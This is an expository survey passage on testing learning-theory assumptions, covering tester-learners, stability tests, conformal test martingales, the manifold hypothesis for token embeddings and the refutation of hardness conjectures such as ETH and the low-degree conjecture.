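Assumptions about the labels can also be tested in this way. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) studies *Massart noise*, in which a halfspace produces the correct labels and each label then flips with a probability that may depend on the input. For example, people who sort mail by hand might mislabel 2% of obvious spam and 40% of borderline newsletters. If the flip probability stays below a fixed limit under one half and the inputs are Gaussian, learners can find a near-optimal halfspace in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The paper gives a tester-learner that also runs in polynomial time. When it accepts, its halfspace is near-optimal even if the labels violate the noise assumption.

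The method starts with a candidate halfspace from any learner that works under Massart noise. Another halfspace can make fewer mistakes only if the candidate is wrong on more than half of the points where the two disagree. For Gaussian inputs and boundaries through the origin, the share of such points depends only on the angle between the boundaries. At 18 degrees, for example, it is 10%. There are too many other halfspaces to check individually, so Goel and colleagues cut the space into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary and compare moments within each strip, which bounds the disagreement with all of them at once. A further test bounds how many of the candidate's mistakes can fall where it disagrees with another halfspace. The procedure is fast enough to run first, and a user needs the slower general method only if it rejects.

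When the noise rate is exactly one half, the labels are coin tosses, and ordinary learning is trivial because no rule is better than any other. Testable learning is still hard. Coin-toss labels satisfy the assumption, so the tester has to accept them, but it may accept only if no halfspace does noticeably better than the learner's output. It must therefore distinguish pure noise from labels that some halfspace predicts better than chance. Goel and colleagues show that this takes super-polynomial time under a standard cryptographic assumption. They also give a lower bound without that assumption, but only for algorithms that use averages over the data instead of individual examples.

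### Algorithms that check their own assumptions

*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, November 2026) extended the idea from learning to *property testing*. A property tester looks up an unknown function's value at relatively few inputs to decide whether the function has some property or differs noticeably from every function that has it. Many testers assume a particular input distribution, and their answers may be wrong if the assumption fails.

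Chen and colleagues let the algorithm abstain, except when the distribution is the expected one. If it accepts or rejects, the answer must be right with high probability under any distribution. A companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026), applies this to halfspaces. The table compares the approximate number of lookups for functions of d features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A *conjunction* is true when certain features all have prescribed values, and a *monotone* function never switches from "yes" to "no" when a feature increases.

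| Property | Assumption trusted | Assumption checked | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 1/ε | 1/ε | d^(1/3) |
| Halfspace | independent of d | at most d^(2/3) | d |
| Monotone function | √d | between 2^(d^(1/4)) and 2^(√d) | 2^d |

Checking the assumption adds almost no work when learning conjunctions. For halfspaces it adds some, but learning still takes less work than it would without the assumption. For monotone functions the number of lookups becomes exponential, even though the algorithm has to be right only when it chooses to answer.

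The companion paper also shows that a small change to a trusted assumption can raise the number of examples a tester needs. With random examples, a tester needs only about √d of them to test for a halfspace under a standard Gaussian, where d is the number of features. If it has to cope with every Gaussian whose variance in some directions is up to 1% above the standard value, it needs on the order of d^(2/3) examples when the permitted distance from a halfspace is small enough. For a million features, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples instead of 1,000.

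### Black-box tests of stability

In all these cases, the designers know the algorithm and can choose a test to suit its proof. Users of complicated commercial or research software often can't do this. They can run the training program on different datasets, but they can't analyse how it works.

An analyst might want to test for *algorithmic stability*. A training algorithm is stable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, leaving out one training example changes its prediction for a new case by no more than a set tolerance. Stability gives guarantees on prediction error without the need to set data aside. Theorists have proved it for some simple methods, such as averaging the nearest neighbours, but cannot currently prove it for many modern algorithms.

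Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, start with a simple test for training sets of size n. It splits the available data into κ separate sets of n examples, trains on each set with and without its last example, and counts how often the prediction for a new case changes too much. The user declares the algorithm stable if the count is low enough. Let α be the permitted probability of declaring an unstable algorithm stable, and let δ* be the true probability of a large change. Kim and Barber prove that no black-box test that is valid for all algorithms and distributions can recognise a stable algorithm with probability above

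α × ((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ.

Their result covers data with real-valued features and labels, and in many cases the simple test reaches the limit exactly. Take α = δ = 0.1 and a perfectly stable algorithm, so that δ* = 0:

| Available data, in multiples of n | Highest chance of recognising stability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 22 | 100% |

A courier firm that wants to train on all its 10,000 labelled deliveries is in the top row. Its stability test can do hardly better than declaring the algorithm stable at random one time in ten. Testing stability for training sets of 500 deliveries instead would raise the chance of declaring the algorithm stable to 82%, but the result would not establish anything definite about a model trained on 10,000.

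The proof uses an algorithm that behaves normally unless one particular value appears in its training data, in which case its output becomes erratic. If the value is rare but still common enough to make the algorithm unstable, it will probably never appear in a test with limited data. Resampling or simulating more data doesn't help, because nobody knows which value to try.

If the data can take only finitely many values, a test could in principle try them all. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) covers this case and also considers limits on computing time. If the test can feed the algorithm at most B training examples in total, B/n replaces κ in one of the paper's bounds, so ample data don't help without enough training runs. Luo and Barber conclude that when data are scarce, exhaustive search is essentially the only way to certify stability for every algorithm. But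 even 100 yes/no features have 2^100 combinations, which is too many to search. The user therefore needs to know something about how the algorithm works, and that knowledge may make a proof possible.

### Betting against exchangeability

Conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, an assumption users can test as the data come in. The user bets against exchangeability at odds that are fair if it holds, and a large profit is evidence that it is false. The idea goes back to Jean Ville's 1939 work on betting, which Vovk and colleagues applied to exchangeability in 2003.

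Suppose the courier firm has 1,000 past deliveries and records how far off each prediction was. For each new delivery it computes a *p-value*, the share of all deliveries so far whose errors were at least as large, with ties broken at random. If the deliveries are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The firm starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each new delivery. This factor averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, so the bet is fair, and the capital is called a *test martingale*.

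Now roadworks begin, and nine deliveries in a row have a p-value of 0.1. The capital rises to 1.4^9, or about 20.7. By Ville's inequality, a fair game starting at 1 has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the firm can reject exchangeability at the 5% level, even though it looked at the result after every delivery. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a user who commits in advance to stopping after, say, 200 observations can use a lower threshold. With that threshold, false alarms exceed the promised rate if monitoring continues beyond the planned stop.

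Always making the same bet is a poor strategy. If nothing changes, this bet typically loses about 4% of the capital per delivery, and after a few hundred deliveries almost nothing is left. The strategies in *WATCH* (2025), a system for monitoring AI models in use, split the capital between bets on small p-values, bets on large ones and a share that isn't bet. Betting on the raw data instead wouldn't work, because, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) points out, a capital process that is fair under exchangeability and uses the full data sequence can't grow at all.

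If a test reduces each case to a single score and the data are independent, no bet based on those scores can detect a change that leaves their distribution the same. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) demonstrates this with a classifier for handwritten digits, using the classifier's confidence in its best guess as the score. The experiment replaced each digit in the data stream with a handwritten letter that had nearly the same score, and the capital behaved as if nothing had changed. When the letters were not matched by score, the test soon raised the alarm.

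The blind spot matters more for some guarantees than for others. The courier's conformal intervals depend only on prediction errors, so a change that leaves the distribution of errors alone also leaves their average coverage intact. The digit classifier's confidence doesn't involve the correct answer, so its accuracy can change while the distribution of confidence stays the same. A model that keeps adapting while in use adds another difficulty, because the model itself produces the scores that are meant to reveal a change. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) investigates this difficulty.

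### The manifold hypothesis

The *manifold hypothesis* is that high-dimensional data lie near a smooth surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of one vase in different light and from different angles vary in only a few ways. If the hypothesis is true, the difficulty of learning may depend on the dimension of the surface instead of the dimension of the whole space.

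Taken literally, the manifold hypothesis rules out almost no finite dataset. Liu, Li and Li (2026), in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds*, prove that for any finite table of distances, some smooth two-dimensional surface contains points whose distances along the surface match the table as closely as one likes. They connect the points by thin tubes of the right lengths and use the outside of the tubes as the surface. For 100 points with a tube between every pair, the surface has 4,851 handles. The hypothesis is testable only if it limits how large and how contorted the surface may be.

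*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) sets such limits by bounding the surface's volume from above and its *reach* from below. The reach is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface, so it is small if the surface bends sharply or nearly touches itself. The paper's algorithm decides whether some surface within roughly these limits lies close to the data on average. The number of examples it needs depends on the dimension, volume and reach of the surface but not on the dimension of the surrounding space. This is a strong theoretical result, but the number can be very large. For a two-dimensional surface with an area of 10, a reach of 0.1 and a mean squared distance of 0.01, the formula gives about 4 trillion examples if its unspecified constant is 1, and the running time is exponential in that number. *Testing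 Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) gives explicit sample sizes for surfaces defined by polynomial equations, but these grow with the surrounding dimension.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, built a test that runs in practice and applied it to language models. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, the *embedding*, for each one. Around a point on a k-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within distance r grows like r^k. Plotted on logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope k, and a significant change of slope within the assumed reach counts against the hypothesis. The test rejected it at a small number of tokens in each model:

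| Model | Tokens | Tokens where the test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test. The smallest p-value for each model is still below one in a million after correcting for the number of tokens tested, so chance is not a plausible explanation. One genuine irregularity would refute the claim that all embeddings lie on a smooth surface with the assumed reach. But Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that a surface with a smaller reach could also produce the rejections. The test therefore shows that the surface is either irregular or sharply bent. It can't confirm the hypothesis for the other 99.9% of tokens, because a failure to reject is uninformative.

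Researchers who rely on the hypothesis have responded by weakening it. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) reads the result as a criticism of using one smooth surface for everything and needs only some local regularity. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes that a smooth surface approximates the data in every sufficiently small neighbourhood of meaning. This assumption is more cautious but harder to refute, since a small enough neighbourhood in a finite vocabulary contains a single token. There is also favourable evidence from hidden states, the numbers a model computes while processing a text. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that they lie near a gently curved surface of about 15 to 22 dimensions in spaces of 768 to 2,048. This doesn't contradict the result on embeddings, because hidden states depend on the surrounding text and a token's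 embedding does not.

### What a passed test covers

Testable learning assumes that the examples used for the test, the examples used for training and the new cases all come from the same distribution. A certificate for a spam filter based on mail from 2010 therefore doesn't cover mail from 2018, which may follow a different distribution.

The usual definition also assumes that the examples are independent. Goel and colleagues can partly avoid this assumption, since their certificate of near-optimality holds for any dataset the algorithm receives. But the certificate then covers only the messages in that dataset, and extending it to new messages requires independence.

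Betting against exchangeability continues while the system is in use, so it can detect later changes, but only after they have begun. The courier's bet multiplies the capital by at most 1.5 per delivery, so capital that starts at 1 can't reach 20 before the eighth delivery, however drastic the change. By then the firm has issued eight intervals without guaranteed coverage.

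## Hardness conjectures and what happened when some were refuted

Many theorems about learning assume that some computational problem has no fast algorithm, and data cannot test that assumption. Theorists use these hardness assumptions to prove that a class has no fast learner, and also to prove lower bounds for testable learning. Researchers have refuted several of these assumptions since 2015, the best known of them in October 2026.

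### Why these claims rest on conjectures

The number of examples a learner needs depends on the *VC dimension* of its class of rules, which measures how many different labelings the rules can produce. Blanc and colleagues point out that this classic result does not account for computing time, because the learner it relies on may have to try every rule. For a class of 2^100 rules, a learner needs only 1,479 examples by the PAC formula, at an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence. But a computer that tried a billion rules per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

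A proof that some class of short, easily computed rules has no fast learner would also prove that P ≠ NP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. P is the set of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time below a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the set of yes/no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could find a short rule that fits the training examples whenever one exists, since checking a proposed rule is easy. By the PAC guarantee, that rule would also do well on new cases, so every such class would have a fast learner.

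Assuming P ≠ NP helps mainly to show hardness for *proper* learners, which must output a rule from the class being learned. For example, a three-term *DNF formula*, an OR of ANDs, could flag a message if it matches at least one of three patterns, where each pattern lists words that must occur and words that must not. Finding such a formula that fits the data is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for all of NP. But each of these formulas is equivalent to an AND of ORs, where every OR takes one condition from each pattern. An *improper* learner, which may output any rule, can start with all possible ORs of three conditions and cross out each one that fails on a spam message. This is fast, since 20 words give only 9,120 such ORs.

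Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, use three-term DNF as an example of a class that is hard for proper learners and easy for improper ones. They add that standard reductions from NP-hard problems are unlikely ever to rule out improper learners. Their own method starts from problems that are hard on *random* inputs. Suppose no fast algorithm can distinguish samples that fit some rule in the class from samples labelled by coin tosses. Then the class has no fast learner, proper or improper, by the following argument:

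1. Run the learner on a sample and measure the training error of the rule it outputs.
2. If the sample fits a rule in the class, the learner does its job and the error is low.
3. If the labels of m examples are coin tosses, any fixed rule has an error of at most one quarter with probability at most 2^(−m/8).
4. A fast learner can output only a limited number of rules. If it reads 1,000 bits, including its own random choices, it has at most 2^1000 possible outputs. For m = 8,160, the chance that any of them has an error of at most one quarter is below 2^1000 × 2^(−1020), or about one in a million.
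5. The error therefore reveals which kind of sample it was, so the learner would give a fast way of distinguishing the two, contrary to the assumption.

This argument is a complete proof, but someone still has to support the assumption about random inputs.

### How theorists weighed the evidence

Conjectures about hardness usually have three kinds of support:

- Researchers have looked for a fast algorithm for a long time without finding one.
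- Reductions connect the problem to many others. A reduction from problem A to problem B converts instances of A into instances of B, so a fast algorithm for B would also solve A.
- Theorists have proved that particular families of algorithms fail on the problem.

The computer scientist Bill Gasarch explained how he weighed evidence for hardness conjectures in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity that he had mostly written about two years earlier. He considered decades of failed attempts worth noting, but not mathematical evidence. For P ≠ NP, he found it more compelling that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and he called his last reason "just my opinion".

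The note applied the same reasoning to narrower conjectures. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether some three of n given integers add up to zero, and the conjecture was that this takes essentially n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which was conjectured to take n³ steps. Gasarch counted only 15 to 20 problems equivalent to each, and regretted that neither had anything like the theorem that every problem in NP reduces to a single one.

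In October 2026 Anthropic found algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths with integer weights. Ignoring constants, the 3SUM algorithm saves about 1% of the work on a million integers compared with n^2 steps. Gasarch suggests conjecturing next that 3SUM takes at least n^1.5 steps, at least until AI finds a slightly faster algorithm. He also lists a conjecture that has been proved, the Unique Games Conjecture.

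These cases show a weakness of reductions as evidence for hardness. A reduction can show that two problems are either both easy or both hard, but not which. It makes hardness more credible mainly because people working on different problems linked by reductions are unknowingly trying to refute the same conjecture, so all their failures count as evidence for it. That evidence is only as good as the methods they have tried.

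### The random-constraint assumption

In the 3-SAT problem, an algorithm is given a formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" and must decide whether some assignment of true or false to the n variables satisfies every clause. A random formula with many more than n clauses almost certainly has no solution, but certifying that a particular formula has none is harder. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that, for any large constant C, no fast algorithm can certify this for most random formulas with Cn clauses. The best known fast algorithms need about n^1.5 clauses.

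Daniely and colleagues needed a much stronger assumption for their results on learning. They considered constraints other than ORs and measured each constraint's complexity by how many inputs must be fixed to make it false. For a majority vote of 25 variables, this number is 13. They assumed that, for certain families of constraints, certification remains hard when the number of random constraints is n², n³ or any other power of n, provided the constraints are complex enough.

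Daniely and colleagues supported their assumption partly with a theorem about *resolution*, a method that derives a contradiction by combining clauses two at a time. Many practical solvers implicitly work this way. The theorem states that, for complex enough constraints, every resolution proof that a random instance has no solution is exponentially long. Their assumption implies that no fast learner exists for DNF formulas with any growing number of terms, or for intersections of a growing number of halfspaces. It also implies that no fast agnostic learner for halfspaces can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the best halfspace's.

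About a year after the assumption was proposed, Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015) gave an algorithm that breaks it, in *How to refute a random CSP*. They showed that the assumption is false even in the three special cases from which Daniely and colleagues had derived results on learning.

To see how the algorithm works, suppose each constraint requires exactly two of four inputs to be true, and write +1 for true and −1 for false. In a satisfied constraint, the four values add up to 0. The square of their sum is 4 plus twice the sum of the six pairwise products, so those products add up to −2 and average −1/3. But if the constraints are random and there are sufficiently more than n of them, a fast algorithm can certify that, under every assignment, the products average close to 0 across the constraints, so no assignment satisfies them all. Up to logarithmic factors, about n constraints are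 also enough for the rule "exactly k of 2k", however large k is.

For the families of constraints in the learning results, Allen and colleagues had to consider products of up to four values, and their algorithm needs about n² constraints. This number doesn't grow as the constraints become more complex, whereas the assumption required it to grow without limit. For a majority vote of 25 or more variables, the algorithm certifies that no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the constraints. The theorem about resolution remained correct, but it doesn't cover the new algorithm, which uses linear algebra to bound averages.

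Daniely and colleagues had called their own assumption strong and proposed looking for a weaker one. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), Daniely describes it as "rather speculative" because it concerned mostly unstudied problems. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) had already proposed a replacement. It returns to ordinary clauses with K variables each, a problem researchers had worked on for about 50 years. The new assumption is that the number of clauses needed for fast certification grows as a power of n, with an exponent that increases without limit as K increases. The best known algorithms need about n^(K/2) clauses. With fewer, resolution and a powerful family of methods based on convex optimisation both fail. Allen and colleagues consider this assumption "quite plausible".

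The weaker assumption initially gave a weaker result, hardness for DNF formulas with more than about log n terms. Servedio describes how Daniely and Vardi later used a slightly different assumption to recover hardness for any number of terms that grows with n. Theorists still had a reason to think DNF formulas are hard to learn, although the original argument had failed.

The new support is also limited. *On Learning vs. Refutation* notes that even the strongest plausible conjecture about random K-SAT would give only a quasi-polynomial lower bound, roughly n^(log n), on the time needed to learn DNF formulas. The best known learner takes far longer, with a running time exponential in about n^(1/3).

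### The low-degree conjecture

Few reductions are known between problems with random inputs, because a reduction must also produce inputs with the right distribution. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, point out that nobody knows how to reduce random 4-SAT to random 3-SAT with comparable numbers of clauses. Theorists therefore came to rely heavily on proofs that restricted classes of algorithms fail, and especially on the *low-degree method*.

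The method applies to problems where an algorithm must detect a hidden pattern in random data. Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices, and a coin toss decides for each pair whether an edge joins them. Someone may then have planted a *clique*, a group of vertices with every possible edge between them. The simplest test counts edges. Without a planted clique, the count averages 249,750 with a standard deviation of about 353. A clique of 100 vertices adds 2,475 edges on average, or 7 standard deviations, so the test detects it. A clique of 20 adds only 95 edges on average, about 0.27 standard deviations, which is too few for the test to detect reliably. An exhaustive search would still detect it, since a random graph of this size almost never contains a clique of 20.

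The number of edges is a degree-1 polynomial in the variables that record which edges are present, and the number of triangles is a degree-3 polynomial. The *low-degree advantage* is the largest shift, in standard deviations, that a hidden pattern causes in any polynomial of degree at most D. Researchers can often calculate it exactly.

In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that a small advantage implies real hardness. In the polynomial-time version, if the advantage stays bounded for degrees up to (log n)^(1+c), with c above zero, then no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect the pattern. A more general version links degree D to a running time of about n^D. The conjecture had three conditions:

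- The data without the pattern consist of independent fair coin tosses.
- Relabelling the vertices doesn't change the distribution of the data with the pattern.
- The algorithm still works after someone tosses the coin again for a fixed share of the edges.

The noise condition excludes Gaussian elimination. This algorithm can detect hidden solutions to linear equations that low-degree polynomials miss, but it fails once a few of the equations are wrong.

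Buhai and colleagues list dozens of applications of the conjecture, including community detection, sparse regression and mixtures of Gaussians. They also report that people took the lack of a counterexample as an argument for it. Their counterexample comes from coding theory. The heights of a random straight line modulo a prime number are independent and uniformly random at any two positions, so a test that uses only two heights at a time can't distinguish them from noise. But two heights determine a third. Polynomials of higher degree have structure that even tests using more heights at once can't detect. Decoding algorithms can still recover these polynomials when most of the values are wrong.

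Buhai and colleagues hide such a polynomial in a graph. With noise rate ε, the low-degree advantage is exactly zero up to degree n^(1−O(ε)), so the conjecture implied that detecting the pattern would take nearly exponential time. But their algorithm detects it in time n^(O(log n)).

That is still more than polynomial time, so the version of the conjecture that matters most for practice survived until July 2026. Then Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, gave a test that takes time proportional to the number of vertex pairs:

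1. The construction assigns a hidden point to each vertex and computes each edge from the points at its two ends. It chooses the points so that any small set of edges looks like independent coin tosses. The advantage is zero up to degree (log n)², and a variant achieves any higher fixed power of log n.
2. The test picks a few "anchor" vertices and writes down a table of which other vertices they connect to.
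3. It adds rows to this table by multiplying small groups of existing rows together.
4. It computes the table's rank, the number of columns that are not combinations of other columns. In a purely random graph, all the columns are almost certainly independent. In the constructed graph, the columns without noise all lie in a small space, so the rank is too low.

If the noise rate is low enough, plenty of columns escape it entirely, and these keep the rank low whatever happens to the rest.

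Both counterexamples use graphs built for the purpose, and neither makes a planted clique easier to find. Buhai and colleagues still count a low-degree bound as evidence of hardness, but ask for more care. Mao concludes that a valid general conjecture needs an additional condition, but nobody knows what that condition is. A low-degree bound for a learning problem therefore now establishes only that one large family of algorithms fails. To conclude more, one has to argue that the problem lacks the kind of hidden algebraic structure that Mao's test exploits.

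### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. This is much stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still hold if 3-SAT took only 2^(√n) steps. The strong version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which each clause has k variables. It states that for every ε above zero there is a k for which k-SAT can't be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

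In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. Since log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c. ETH is therefore false. So is SETH, which implies ETH, and so is *randomised ETH*, which extends the hypothesis to algorithms that toss coins. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes a machine-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, a separate refutation by Anthropic, and two simpler proofs that followed at once.

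*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the algorithm with a small example. Five of the eight settings of x₁, x₂ and x₃ satisfy both "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", but the clauses share x₂, so one can't count the settings for each clause separately and multiply. The algorithm therefore changes the second clause gradually, replacing x₂ with a mixture of (1 − T) parts x₂ and T parts x₃. The count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause mentions only x₃, so the formula splits into two parts with 3 and 1 solutions, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the slope of −2, the algorithm works back to T = 0 and gets 5. For large formulas, it uses many values of T at which the formula nearly splits, and reconstructs a polynomial of higher degree.

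In practice the new bound changes nothing. If the constant hidden in the O were 3, the bound would beat trying all 2^n settings only for formulas with more than about 10^126 variables. Dias and Lima extracted the constants from OpenAI's sharpest proof. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, that proof guarantees a speed-up only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. But ETH was about growth as n goes to infinity, and the theorems that relied on it needed it in that form.

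The reductions that had made ETH useful also extended the consequences of its refutation to other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set among the graph problems that gain subexponential algorithms. It does not obtain such algorithms for several problems whose solutions must form a connected piece of the graph, because the natural way to write that requirement as a formula uses about n log n variables, too many for the new algorithm to help. Fortnow gives the travelling salesman problem as another case with no improvement.

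### Learning results that assumed ETH

Theorists had used ETH and its variants to derive lower bounds for several learning problems. A *decision tree* classifies a case through a sequence of yes/no questions, and its size is the number of possible end points.

| Learning task | Assumption | Running time ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees and DNF formulas of size s, with a DNF formula as output | Randomised ETH | n^(Õ(log log s)) |
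| Monotone versions of these classes | Randomised ETH | n^(Õ(log log s)) |
| Monotone formulas of size n, with a monotone circuit as output | Randomised ETH | n^(o(log n)) |
| Training kernel methods on n examples to high accuracy | SETH | n^(2−ε) |

Koch, Strassle and Tan proved the bound for decision trees and DNF formulas, and Bshouty extended it to the monotone versions in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (2023). The bound on training time comes from a 2017 study by Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt of *empirical risk minimisation*, the search for the rule with the lowest training loss. Blanc and colleagues also assumed randomised ETH for the sharper form of their theorem, but the basic form needs only a weaker conjecture that is still open.

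All these theorems remain valid. The proof for decision trees, for example, shows that a fast enough learner would yield an algorithm for 3-SAT that is impossible under ETH. Before October 2026, this was a reason to believe that no such learner exists. Such algorithms for 3-SAT are now known, so the theorem is no longer evidence against a fast learner.

The conclusion may still be true. The reductions turn learners into algorithms for 3-SAT, but not the other way round, so OpenAI's algorithm doesn't yield a fast learner. Encoding the search for a decision tree as a formula and solving it would take far longer than the best known method, which dates from 1989 and takes time n^(O(log s)). Fortnow makes the same point about the other consequences of ETH and SETH. A 2016 blog post, *waves hazards and guesses*, proposed calling results that depend on SETH "extrapolated" and results that assume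 nothing "ground". If theorists had adopted the first label, fewer might have treated the lower bounds as settled.

### What the Satisfiability Hypothesis preserves

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). Stearns and Hunt proposed SH in 1990. It states that no algorithm can decide in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any ε above zero, whether a formula of length L has a solution. The new algorithm doesn't violate SH, because √log n grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

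Brunner and colleagues prove a general rule for converting old results. Suppose a reduction turns 3-SAT formulas of size L into instances of another problem, and some measure N of those instances is at most L^b. Then SH rules out algorithms for that problem that take time 2^(N^(1/b−ε)). For vertex cover, b is 1, so the excluded time changes from 2^(o(n)) to 2^(n^(1−ε)). The reduction may take time up to 2^(L^α) for some α below 1.

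How much of a learning result survives depends on the size of the learning problem that the reduction constructs. Suppose the problem has n features and log n is about √L. Then n^(log n) is about 2^L, so ETH would rule out learners that take time n^(o(log n)). SH still rules out time n^((log n)^(1−δ)) for every δ above zero, so learning still takes more than polynomial time. Similarly, for one of the graph problems that Brunner and colleagues analyse, the excluded time changes from 2^(o(k²)) to 2^(k^(2−ε)). The bound for monotone formulas has the n^(log n) form, so it should survive in this weaker version if its reduction also makes log n about √L and SH also holds for randomised algorithms.

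The bounds for decision trees and DNF formulas are probably less secure. If their reduction were fast enough for the conversion rule, ETH would have given a stronger result. With log n at about L^0.9, for instance, it would have ruled out time of about n^((log n)^0.11), which eventually far exceeds n^(log log n). The proof reached only log log s, which suggests that it constructs problems too large for SH to be useful.

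SH can't replace SETH as support for the quadratic bound on training time either. Reductions from SETH typically turn a formula with v variables into about 2^(v/2) examples. A learner that takes n^1.9 steps on n examples, instead of n², would then solve the formula in about 2^(0.95v) steps instead of 2^v. That running time would have contradicted SETH, but SH allows it.

Xiaoyu Li addresses these questions in *What does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mean for learning theory?*, posted on 29 October 2026. As Brunner and colleagues describe it, Li proposes a family of hypotheses, one for each positive constant c. Each states that no randomised algorithm solves formulas of length L in time 2^(L/(log L)^c). The new algorithms refute the hypotheses with c below 1/2 and leave the rest open. This approach can preserve logarithmic factors that SH loses, but its bounds are closer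 to the running times of known algorithms, so a modest improvement could refute more of the family. An improvement that changed only the power of the logarithm would not refute SH. Brunner and colleagues still include a section on what to assume if SH fails too.

### Hardness from noisy linear equations

Some lower bounds for learning come from cryptography instead of 3-SAT. The *learning with errors* problem (LWE) starts with a secret list of n numbers modulo q. Each sample is a random list of n numbers and its inner product with the secret, to which a small random error has been added. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would recover the secret from slightly more than n samples. The usual assumption is that, with the errors, no fast algorithm can even distinguish the samples from random numbers.

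Many modern encryption schemes depend on the assumption that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, so cryptographers have good reason to attack it. An unusual kind of reduction also supports the assumption. An algorithm that solves random instances of LWE would give a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in high dimensions, for every lattice, including the hardest ones.

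In November 2026 Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, used LWE to prove new lower bounds for decision trees and for *juntas*, which are rules that depend on only a few of the N available features. The proof turns a learner into an attack on an encryption scheme by Oded Regev:

1. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits. Each ciphertext serves as an input and the encrypted bit as its label, so the correct rule is decryption with the secret key.
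2. Decryption normally uses all n numbers in the main part of the ciphertext. To make it depend on few features, Vardi divides them into blocks and lists, for each block, the contribution to decryption under every possible value of the corresponding part of the secret. With n = 6, q = 36 and blocks of two, this gives three tables of 1,296 entries. Decryption then reads one entry from each table and one further number.
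3. Rounding the entries reduces the number of bits that decryption reads. The rule is now a junta, and a learner for juntas can predict the bits in new ciphertexts.
4. The attacker tries this with a public key that consists either of LWE samples or of random numbers. In the random case the ciphertext contains almost no information about the bit, so the learner can do hardly better than guess. Its success rate shows which case it is.

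Vardi shows that if no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(o(n)), then no algorithm learns decision trees of up to N leaves in time N^(o(log N/(log log N)²)). The best known algorithm takes N^(O(log N)), so the exponents differ only by a factor of (log log N)². The result also covers improper learners, whereas Koch, Strassle and Tan required the learner to output a DNF formula. Decision trees thus have a better-supported lower bound than they had before ETH was refuted. The bound applies when the inputs may follow any distribution, and Vardi leaves open whether one can prove a similar bound when all inputs are equally likely.

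The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so it supports no conclusion about the hardness of learning.

Like ETH, an assumption that excludes every 2^(o(n)) algorithm for LWE could be refuted by an algorithm only slightly faster than exponential. Vardi therefore also proves bounds from a weaker assumption, which excludes only algorithms running in time 2^(O(n^β)) for one fixed β between 1/2 and 1. An LWE algorithm that runs in time 2^(n/√log n) would refute the stronger assumption but not the weaker one. With β = 2/3, the weaker assumption still rules out learning decision trees with N leaves in about N^((log N)^(1/3)) time, ignoring log log factors.

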